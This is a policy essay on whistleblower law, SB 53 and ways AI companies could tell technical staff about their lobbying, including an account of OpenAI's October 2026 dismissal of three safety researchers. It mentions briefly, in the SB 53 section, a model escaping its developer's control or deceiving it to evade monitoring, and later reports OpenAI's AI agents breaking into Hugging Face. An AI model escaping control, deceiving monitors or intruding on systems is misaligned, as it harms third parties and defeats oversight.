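Labour law protects some political speech. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled for workers who wanted to hand out a newsletter opposing an anti-union law and criticising a veto of a higher minimum wage. Both subjects affected them as employees. But in 1953 the Court had upheld the dismissal of television technicians who handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute.

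A public letter criticising an AI company's lobbying looks more like the technicians' leaflets. Google employees who objected to Project Maven might have had a better case if they had to work on it themselves, but a court could have ruled either way.

California law is more helpful to objectors. Sections 1101 and 1102 of its Labor Code forbid employers to control employees' political activities or to influence them by threatening dismissal. These sections probably protect an OpenAI researcher who donates to a super PAC that opposes Greg Brockman's, or one who signed the 2024 letter supporting SB 1047. They don't allow either researcher to reveal confidential information while doing so.

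In practice, many objectors rely on their employer's tolerance. Curi reported that AI companies largely let top researchers give their opinions on X. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. A company can withdraw this freedom at any time, and engineers who are easy to replace have less of it.

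### Giving documents to officials or the press

Employees have the most protection when they report to officials. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects those who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law to a government agency or someone senior at their company. Since 2016, federal law has given employees immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation. An SEC rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency.

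Employees of defence contractors have further protection if they report certain kinds of wrongdoing on a Pentagon contract, including lawbreaking, gross mismanagement and a substantial danger to public safety. They may report to a member of Congress or an inspector general, among others. It is less clear whether this protection covers the "other transaction" agreements that the Pentagon uses for many AI deals, because the law refers to contracts and grants.

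These laws generally don't protect an employee who gives documents to a reporter. The company can dismiss the employee and sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement, and the government can prosecute anyone who leaks classified material.

A confidentiality agreement can therefore forbid staff to show outsiders an unpublished bill, a lobbying plan or a contract, but it can't lawfully stop them reporting a crime to the authorities. In a 2024 complaint, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements went further than the law allows. Senators then questioned Sam Altman about the agreements, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. Departing staff who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company had risked losing their vested equity. OpenAI dropped that threat after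 Vox published the documents. An unenforceable clause can still keep people quiet, since few employees will risk most of their savings to test it in court.

### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a chapter specifically for employees of AI developers. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year are classed as large frontier developers and have extra duties. The details below come from the statute's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

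The main protections cover only an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone, or deceiving the developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This definition almost certainly covers a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but probably not an engineer who makes training faster or a member of the policy team, who would know far more about the lobbying. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the protections before passing the bill, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. Employees outside the definition can still report violations of SB 53 under section 1102.5.

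The law also limits what a covered employee can report, and to whom. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk
- the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules

They can report this to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists and outside safety groups are not on the list. The law doesn't define "federal authority", so it is unclear whether a single member of Congress counts.

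SB 53 defines catastrophic risk using thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage, which Anthropic reused in its draft bill. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A researcher alarmed by a lawful military use of a model would therefore get little protection from it, regardless of how many deaths the researcher feared.

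SB 53 makes it easier for employees to win in court. An employee has to show that a protected report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can also block the punishment temporarily, and when deciding whether to, it must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees into silence.

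Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. Employees need only a good-faith belief, a lower standard than reasonable cause, and the company must update them monthly on the investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone accused in a report. But the company doesn't have to accept concerns about lobbying through the channel, because the requirement covers only the same two kinds of concern.

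Developers must tell covered employees about these rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes this as a duty to notify all employees and give them written notice every year. The statute is narrower on both points, so an engineer outside the safety teams may never receive the notice. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticizes the law's protections overall but praises the secure channel and the notices.

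### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. Good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time are exempt. Only the attorney general can sue, and only large developers face the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million.

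The ban also covers unpublished statements. If a company's lobbyist privately told a senator that a model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, when the company's tests had found that it could, the company might have violated SB 53. A covered employee could report the lobbyist's claim to the attorney general. The company would probably answer that the First Amendment protects its right to petition the government, and it is hard to predict how a court would rule.

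A company's claim about its policy position, such as "We support mandatory audits," would be hard to treat as a statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it.

### New York, Congress and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. An early draft also protected whistleblowers, but legislators removed those protections before passing the bill. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law instead protects employees, former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe is illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

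Section 740 is in some ways broader than SB 53, because it covers every kind of job and has no 50-casualty threshold. Employees can report to a supervisor or a public body, including a member of a legislature, but must normally try to tell their employer before going to a public body.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. If passed, it would protect employees and contractors who report security flaws that could let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law, or failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also stop companies from using confidentiality or arbitration agreements to take these protections away. A report that a company had lobbied for a weaker law would rarely qualify for protection.

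The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2026. Employees can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities, and companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel. Unlike most US law, the directive can also protect someone who goes to the press. That person must generally have reported to the authorities and received no adequate response within the deadline, usually three months. They can go public sooner if the public is in imminent danger, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

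EU whistleblower law mainly helps people who work in the EU. A researcher in San Francisco could send information to European regulators, but might struggle to use European law against an American employer. Google DeepMind's London staff have to rely on British law.

### If a researcher finds a contradiction

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco works for a company that publicly supports a bill requiring outside audits of AI models. In a shared folder, she finds an email in which her company's policy team asks a senator's aide to delete the audit clause.

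If an employee reports that her company's lobbying contradicts its public statements, her main problem is that the company has probably done nothing illegal. Companies have a constitutional right to petition the government, and no general law requires their lobbying to match what they say publicly. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking or danger, so they generally don't cover reports of hypocrisy alone.

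She would probably fail if she argued that a weaker audit law makes a catastrophe more likely, even if she is right about the danger. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as arising from the development, storage, use or deployment of a model, and asking a senator to change a bill is none of these.

| What she does | Is she protected? |
|---|---|
| Asks the policy team about the email | Probably not if she asks alone. Labour law might help if she and her colleagues connect it to their working conditions |
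| Uses the SB 53 anonymous channel | Probably not, though the company may not find out who she is |
| Says publicly that she supports audits, without mentioning the email | Probably, under California's law on political activity |
| Reveals the email on social media | Probably not, and she may breach her confidentiality agreement |
| Sends the email to the attorney general | Only if she reasonably believes it shows a violation of the law or a catastrophic danger |
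| Gives the email to a reporter | Almost certainly not |

Her position would be stronger if the email also misdescribed the company's safety tests, because she could then report a possible violation of SB 53. If the company had left that quarter's lobbying out of its federal report entirely, she could report that under section 1102.5. Leaving out only its opposition to the audit clause wouldn't be enough, since companies don't have to state which side they took in these reports.

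The answer is less certain if the company is selling shares to the public. Suppose it told investors in its S-1 that it supports mandatory audits. She could argue that the email makes the statement misleading, and SEC rules would protect her right to report it. The company could reply that few investors would care about one clause in a bill. To qualify for protection from retaliation, she would need to show that she reasonably believed there was a violation, which might be difficult.

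### Whether staff know the procedures

Most people who eventually go to the authorities raise the problem with their employer first. Three-quarters of those who received awards from the SEC's whistleblower programme had done so. A company's internal reporting procedure therefore matters a great deal, but outsiders often can't read it.

In July 2025 AIWI, the nonprofit behind the anonymous survey of AI employees, began a campaign asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and figures on how well those policies work. At the time, only OpenAI, of the six companies AIWI had looked at, had published its policy, and it had done so only after the dispute over its exit agreements.

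Current and former staff told the campaigners that many employees did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One knew little about the procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. Another expected subtle consequences, rather than dismissal, for using the official channels. These interviews don't establish how common such views are, and people who talk to a whistleblowing group may be unusually worried. Still, the discomfort about asking reflects a real problem, because an employee who asks how to report a concern may appear to have one.

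The campaign's count may be out of date, because companies have since had to respond to new rules. SB 53 requires them to notify covered employees of their rights but does not require them to publish their internal policies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, encourages companies to remind workers of their whistleblowing policy every year and suggests publishing it online. A published policy would help applicants compare employers, and current staff could read it without asking anyone. It would help someone worried about lobbying only if it covered concerns about lawful conduct.

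### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company later alleged a pattern of violations but gave no details.

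Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of how its AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, and gave him nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking company secrets. According to NPR, he denied leaking any.

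OpenAI told Wang she had accessed an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say she had received the access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it, but IT failed to do so. They say that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it to the executive within minutes. They also write that Balesni had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that none of the three was the source of a September press report about OpenAI's newest model.

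OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that the violations went beyond the work with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff, a research leader agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, including keeping external auditors inside the company and setting clear rules for working with them.

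According to reports in late October, OpenAI had looked through the researchers' own phones. They had been messaging Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, on Signal with disappearing messages turned on. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected them of leaking model designs. Disappearing messages make it harder to establish what someone shared, but many people use them for ordinary privacy, so they are weak evidence of a leak.

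Neither side has said that the dismissals concerned lobbying, government contracts or political money. Some of the researchers' work was close to policy. Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree on limits for models that humans can't monitor, and Wang had coined the term "pacing", which was later used in a petition to slow AI development. The petition was signed by 394 OpenAI employees. OpenAI gave neither Balesni's effort nor Wang's term as a reason for dismissal.

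SB 53 would probably not protect what the researchers told METR or Greenblatt, because neither is on its list of people a covered employee can report to. It could protect warnings they gave their managers about a catastrophic risk. If they could show that such a warning contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. The public evidence doesn't establish whether such a warning contributed.

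Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman on October 29 about three dismissed "apparent whistleblowers", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

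The lawmakers asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and set a November 13 deadline for answers to 11 sets of questions. They could not force OpenAI to reply, because individual members of Congress can't issue subpoenas and Republicans controlled the House committees that can. Such a promise might reassure some staff, but they would still need to know which outsiders they could talk to and what they could share. Korbak and his colleagues had asked OpenAI to specify both in writing.

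## Ways to inform staff inside the company

US law gives most employees no right to hear about their company's lobbying, and federal lobbying filings don't show which side the company took. Technical staff therefore rely largely on the company to tell them, and it could do so in at least eight ways.

| Mechanism | Who tells whom | What, and when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | Executives tell all staff | A public statement, before it appears | In use at OpenAI |
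| Question session | Executives or the policy team answer staff | Whatever staff ask, at meetings or in chat | In use at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Internal log | Policy team tells technical staff | Bills, positions and proposed text, within days | Possible in principle |
| Delayed release | Policy team tells all staff | Text sent to officials, after a fixed delay | Possible in principle |
| Staff delegates | Policy team tells a few employees, who report to colleagues | Everything, before it goes out | Possible in principle |
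| Union or works council | Employer tells employees' representatives | Whatever the law or an agreement requires | Union drive under way at Google DeepMind |
| Board review | Policy team tells directors | A summary of political activity, at least yearly | In use at Microsoft |
| Outside audit | Auditor tells staff and the public | Whether private lobbying matches public positions, yearly | Possible in principle; ratings based on public evidence exist |

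"Possible in principle" marks a logical possibility. Some company may already use such a mechanism without having said so in public.

### Previews and question sessions

A company loses little by showing staff a statement early, because it is about to publish the text anyway. OpenAI showed staff its June 1 statement on super PACs on the day of publication, which left them little time to get anything changed. With a week's notice, a researcher could point out that a statement exaggerates what a safety test can detect. But even an early preview covers only what the company plans to say in public.

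Staff choose the subject in a question session, but they need to know enough to ask. An engineer who has never heard of a discussion draft won't ask about its audit provisions. Staff may also find an answer convincing without being able to check it. One participant in an online discussion recalled Anthropic employees saying that Amodei gave compelling answers to probing questions at meetings and on Slack. The same person warned that a leader who is good at reassuring people can leave them with a false impression. Written answers would help, because staff could later compare them with a filing or a bill.

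Mikhail Samin's essay criticising Anthropic includes questions for employees to ask themselves, Amodei, the policy team and the board. One is why the company consistently opposes regulation that would slow everyone down. This question presupposes that the company does so, and Samin wrote it before Anthropic proposed mandatory tests and audits in June 2026. Another is whether Jack Clark, a co-founder who has dealt with lawmakers for the company, acts with the other leaders or on his own. Anthropic could answer that question with records of who approved what.

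Samin also suggests that employees write down in advance what evidence would make them leave. Doing so makes it harder for them to explain away a weak bill after reading it. They can do this without the company's help, but it only works if the evidence reaches them.

Outsiders have had little success in questioning AI companies. In *Questions for labs*, Stein-Perlman (2024) published a list of questions he had sent to several of them a week earlier. Only one person had replied, in a personal capacity, and answered none of the questions. Many of the questions concerned safety practices. In the comments, a reader suggested adding some about policy, such as what each company was lobbying for and how much it spent. Another commenter doubted that listing such questions would achieve much, but later agreed that companies should say more about their lobbying. A question that an employee asks in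 front of colleagues is harder for a company to ignore than an email from a stranger.

### An internal log

The policy team would keep an internal log listing each bill it works on, the company's position, the changes it has requested and the text it has sent. Companies already collect some of this for their quarterly lobbying reports. The log would add the company's position and the text.

Anthropic's work on SB 1047 shows why a log that plainly states the company's position would help. Samin argues that the company never formally supported the bill, even after Amodei sent the governor a cautiously favourable letter. Letters of support in California customarily say "support" in the subject line. Samin says Amodei's did not, although Anthropic's earlier letter had stated its position there. He alleges that staff still got the impression that the company backed the bill. A log would have required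 the policy team to choose between "support" and "neutral", and an employee could have questioned the choice.

By Samin's count, lawmakers fully met five of Anthropic's nine requests, partly met three and rejected one. Staff with a log could check this count themselves. They would learn less about phone calls and private dinners, because the log could contain only a participant's summary of what people said.

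A company could also record its positions immediately but release the text to staff later. The delay would protect an ongoing negotiation for a while, but it would also give staff less time to influence the text.

### How a log would have handled Anthropic's draft bill

If Anthropic had kept such a log while it worked on its federal discussion draft, the policy team would have added an entry within two days of sending text to Congress. Each entry would have named who approved the text and who read all of it, and staff could have opened the text after 14 days. The date congressional offices received the draft isn't public, so this timetable assumes they received the final version on September 29, the day of the last known edit.

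1. In June, the policy team opens an entry for the Advanced AI Framework and links to the published proposals.
2. Congressional offices ask for legislative text, and Amodei tells the team to go ahead. The log records his approval.
3. On September 29, the team sends the draft. It fills in a form about which state laws the draft would override, who could block a model and where the text differs from the framework. Amodei hasn't read the draft, so his name is missing from the list of readers.
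4. By October 1, staff can read the form. A researcher who evaluates models asks who will check that evaluators are competent.
5. On October 13, the text opens to all staff, who compare it with the framework.
6. On October 16, Politico publishes the draft.

With a delay of seven days, staff would have had the draft on October 6, three days before the public did. That is too late to stop the team from sending it, but early enough to ask for a correction. Anthropic promised to revise the wording within days of the leak, so a quick correction was feasible. With a delay of 30 days, staff would have waited until October 29 and would have read the draft in Politico first.

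Before October 13, staff would have had to rely on the team to fill in the form well. If the drafters thought the text matched the framework, as the company later told Politico, they would probably have reported no important differences.

The list of readers might have been more useful than the text. On October 1 any employee could have seen from the list that Amodei, the chief executive, hadn't read the bill, and asked him about it at his next fortnightly meeting. He could then have read it, or told the team to get a second opinion before more offices saw the bill.

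### Staff delegates

A company could give a few technical employees full access to its policy work instead of informing thousands of people. These employees would read drafts before the policy team sent them, keep the details confidential and tell colleagues whether the drafts matched the company's public positions.

Delegates are useful only if they would pass on bad news. If executives choose them, they may choose people who rarely complain. Delegates would be more credible if their colleagues elected them for a fixed term and they could issue a warning without the policy team's permission. They would also need a lawyer's help with the legal wording.

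Delegates could come to share the policy team's outlook after months of working with it. Replacing them regularly would reduce that risk, but each new group would have to learn the job. In the United States, delegates should not deal with pay or working conditions, because labour law restricts employer-created committees that do.

### Unions and works councils

The union drive at Google DeepMind's London office is the main current attempt to give an AI developer's staff a formal voice. Fortune (2026) reported that members of the Communication Workers Union at the company voted by 98% to seek recognition in May 2026. That figure doesn't include staff outside the union.

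Google refused to recognise a union voluntarily but agreed to talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service, according to *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (Communication Workers Union, 2026). After a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, Google also agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026). By December, a vote was approaching on whether a union would negotiate for about 1,200 DeepMind employees, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026).

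The workers want a right to refuse projects on moral grounds and an independent body to oversee ethics. They also want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. None of these demands is for information about lobbying or contracts. But a right to refuse a project is of little use to someone who can't find out what the project is for, so the union might also have to ask for that information.

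Organisers told Steinhorn that management thinks negotiations are limited to holiday pay and hours. British law partly supports management. A union that wins recognition through the statutory process gains the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but it can bargain over other matters only if the employer agrees. The union can request information it needs for that bargaining, but the employer can withhold some of it, including facts received in confidence. So the union could probably see the terms of a Pentagon contract only if Google agreed to show them.

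Another British rule lets employees without a union ask their employer to set up arrangements for informing and consulting them. It applies to organisations with at least 50 employees, and the request must come from at least 2% of the staff and no fewer than 15 people. If the 1,200 London employees counted as the workforce, 24 of them could make the request. The default arrangements cover the likely development of the business and decisions that would substantially change how people work. A large military contract might qualify, but lobbying to amend a bill almost certainly wouldn't.

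Works councils, which represent employees in many European countries, have similar limits. A German company with a works council and more than 100 permanent employees must inform a committee of staff about its finances and plans, but it can withhold trade secrets. The law does not list lobbying among the subjects to be covered. American law has no equivalent, so most technical staff at the leading developers could get a works council's powers only if their employer chose to grant them.

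### Boards, audits and ratings

Some boards already review political activity. Microsoft's has a committee whose duties include it. Directors can demand documents that an engineer can't, and they can ask a chief executive whether anyone senior has read a bill. But staff learn nothing from a board review unless the board tells them its conclusion. Samin says even some people at Anthropic don't know how much its board knows or can do.

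An outside auditor could compare a company's private requests with its public positions and publish its conclusions. Oil companies have made similar comparisons themselves. In 2019, Shell compared the climate positions of 19 trade associations with its own and decided to leave one of them. If the AI company paid for the audit, the auditor might be lenient to keep the work, as critics feared evaluators would be under Anthropic's draft bill.

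For now, outsiders rate companies on what is already public. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine AI companies. One of its 37 indicators covers how companies engage with proposed AI safety laws. For this, the institute gathered public statements, testimony, consultation responses and trade associations' positions. It noted, for instance, that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed Illinois's SB 315, while a trade association that includes Google and Meta had opposed it.

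The index reported that reassuring messages from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It recommended that OpenAI and Google DeepMind bring their policy positions into line with their safety commitments. It didn't make the same recommendation to Anthropic, which received the highest grade for information sharing, a B+. But the index only covered evidence up to June 3, before Anthropic drafted its federal bill. Even with a later cutoff, reviewers who relied on public evidence couldn't have seen the draft until it leaked.

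The reviewers gave one grade for all ten indicators in the category and chose their own weights, so readers can't tell how much lobbying counted. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on AI policy, and another indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement against superintelligence that the institute promoted. Employees can still use the index as a list of public positions to compare with what they hear at work.

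The institute also surveyed the companies about their whistleblowing policies. Anthropic and Meta said their policies explicitly covered misleading outsiders about AI capabilities, or "discrepancies between public claims and internal practices". OpenAI didn't select that option, and Google DeepMind skipped this part of the survey. If an Anthropic researcher found that the company had privately asked lawmakers to delete an audit clause it supported in public, the researcher might therefore be able to report it internally. The company could reply that "practices" means how it handles safety, not what it asks of lawmakers. Anthropic also added a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations of its safety policy, and it could extend this to questions about lobbying.

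### How the mechanisms compare

The table compares the eight mechanisms against the four forms of the information gap.

| Mechanism | Nobody tells staff | Staff hear late | Staff hear the position but don't see the text | Leaders don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | Helps only with positions the company will publish | Helps if early enough | No help | No help |
| Question session | Helps if someone knows to ask | Helps a little | Helps if staff can request the text | May prompt a leader to check |
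| Internal log | Helps, except with unrecorded talks | Helps | Helps if it includes the text | Helps if it names who read the text |
| Delayed release | Helps eventually | No help | Helps after the delay | May reveal mistakes, but late |
| Staff delegates | Colleagues learn the verdict | Helps | Delegates see the text, colleagues don't | Helps if delegates can alert leaders |
| Union or works council | Helps on a few subjects | Helps on a few subjects | Rarely helps | No help |
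| Board review | No help unless the board reports to staff | No help | No help | Helps if directors read the text |
| Outside audit | Helps once a year | No help | Helps through a yearly verdict | Helps, but late |

An internal log that includes the text behind each position would inform staff best, but only if the policy team fills it in honestly. Delegates could check some of the entries, so the two methods would work well together. Previews and question sessions are the easiest to arrange and the ones AI developers are known to use, but they show staff little of the text behind a position.

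### Leaks, bargaining and dissent

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people who have access. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking a document, independently of everyone else. The chance that at least one of *n* people leaks it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 0.5% for five delegates, 4.9% for a team of 50 and 99.3% for a company of 5,000.

These numbers are invented, and people don't leak at random. Brockman's message to staff about his donations took months to reach the press. Still, a company should assume that anything it shows to thousands of employees may become public. It can accept that risk for text that congressional offices already have, but it should leave its fallback position in a negotiation out of the log until the talks end.

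A log that lets staff read every document lobbyists send could also lead lobbyists to send fewer documents and make more phone calls. Employees would then learn less, even though the company would look more open. Delegates could reduce this problem by asking lobbyists about their conversations, though they would have to trust the answers.

Staff who ask awkward questions in an open channel identify themselves to their managers. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, some of their colleagues may have become more cautious, whatever the reason for the dismissals. DeepMind's employment contract bars researchers for life from criticising the company, according to Steinhorn, although the company is looking to change that clause. Letting staff ask questions anonymously would protect those who disagree with management.

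Employees can also put pressure on each other. An engineer who thinks a popular safety bill is badly written may hesitate to say so when hundreds of colleagues have signed a letter supporting it. Delegates elected by a large majority might not represent that engineer.

### Researchers' influence on company policy

Informed researchers could also gain power over public policy without answering to the public, and some already have a good deal of it. Elite AI researchers are so scarce that companies have offered some of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, Curi reported for Axios in October 2026. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. OpenAI had recently backed a California bill on independent audits at the last minute, and its staff claimed some credit for the company's shift towards working with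 state lawmakers.

A single unnamed source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and said the company no longer led on policy. A White House official told Curi the opposite, calling OpenAI an incredible partner and pointing to an accord it had just signed with the president. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed debate inside the company but said that "what ultimately drives our policy positions is what we're seeing in our own technology". The spokesperson was responding to the claim that staff had changed OpenAI's positions, and didn't address whether the company had lost influence in Washington.

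One anonymous remark is weak evidence that researchers damaged OpenAI's standing, especially since another official disagreed. Executives also had their own reasons to change course. Curi's sources said the executives had adapted to a growing political backlash and were now trying to shape rules they considered inevitable.

The worry about accountability is still reasonable. Voters didn't choose OpenAI's researchers, and a few scientists who threaten to resign could block a policy that most people want. But voters didn't choose its policy team or president either. A company can tell researchers what it is asking for without giving them a veto, though a researcher who is very hard to replace may have one in practice. It could reduce insiders' advantage by publishing its requests once the delay for staff ends, so that voters and lawmakers can judge them too.

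Researchers can also reach lawmakers without going through the policy team. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which warned about the race to build superintelligence, received more than 100 million views within days. Colleagues backed him, including Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Lichtenberg also pointed out that a large audience doesn't make a warning more likely to be true.

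Open letters put pressure on both companies and governments. In the February letter, Google and OpenAI employees argued that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that its rival would agree. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signatories wrote that this could work only while they didn't know one another's positions. Staff learned from the letter what colleagues at a rival company thought, which their own employers were unlikely to tell them.

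The largest such effort was Pacing the Frontier, published on July 28, 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI development. It didn't ask any company to slow down, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said many signatories didn't want a pause, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A first-day copy of the list, saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

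Almost a quarter of the people who signed the letter on the first day withheld their names. Some may have feared their employers, although people also stay anonymous for other reasons. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed too, so the letter was not purely a protest by staff. Their signatures probably made it safer for staff to sign, and may have made some feel that they should.

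Anthropic's draft bill, last edited two months later, left out pacing. The hundreds of Anthropic employees who had signed the letter would have needed to see the draft to ask about the omission before the leak.
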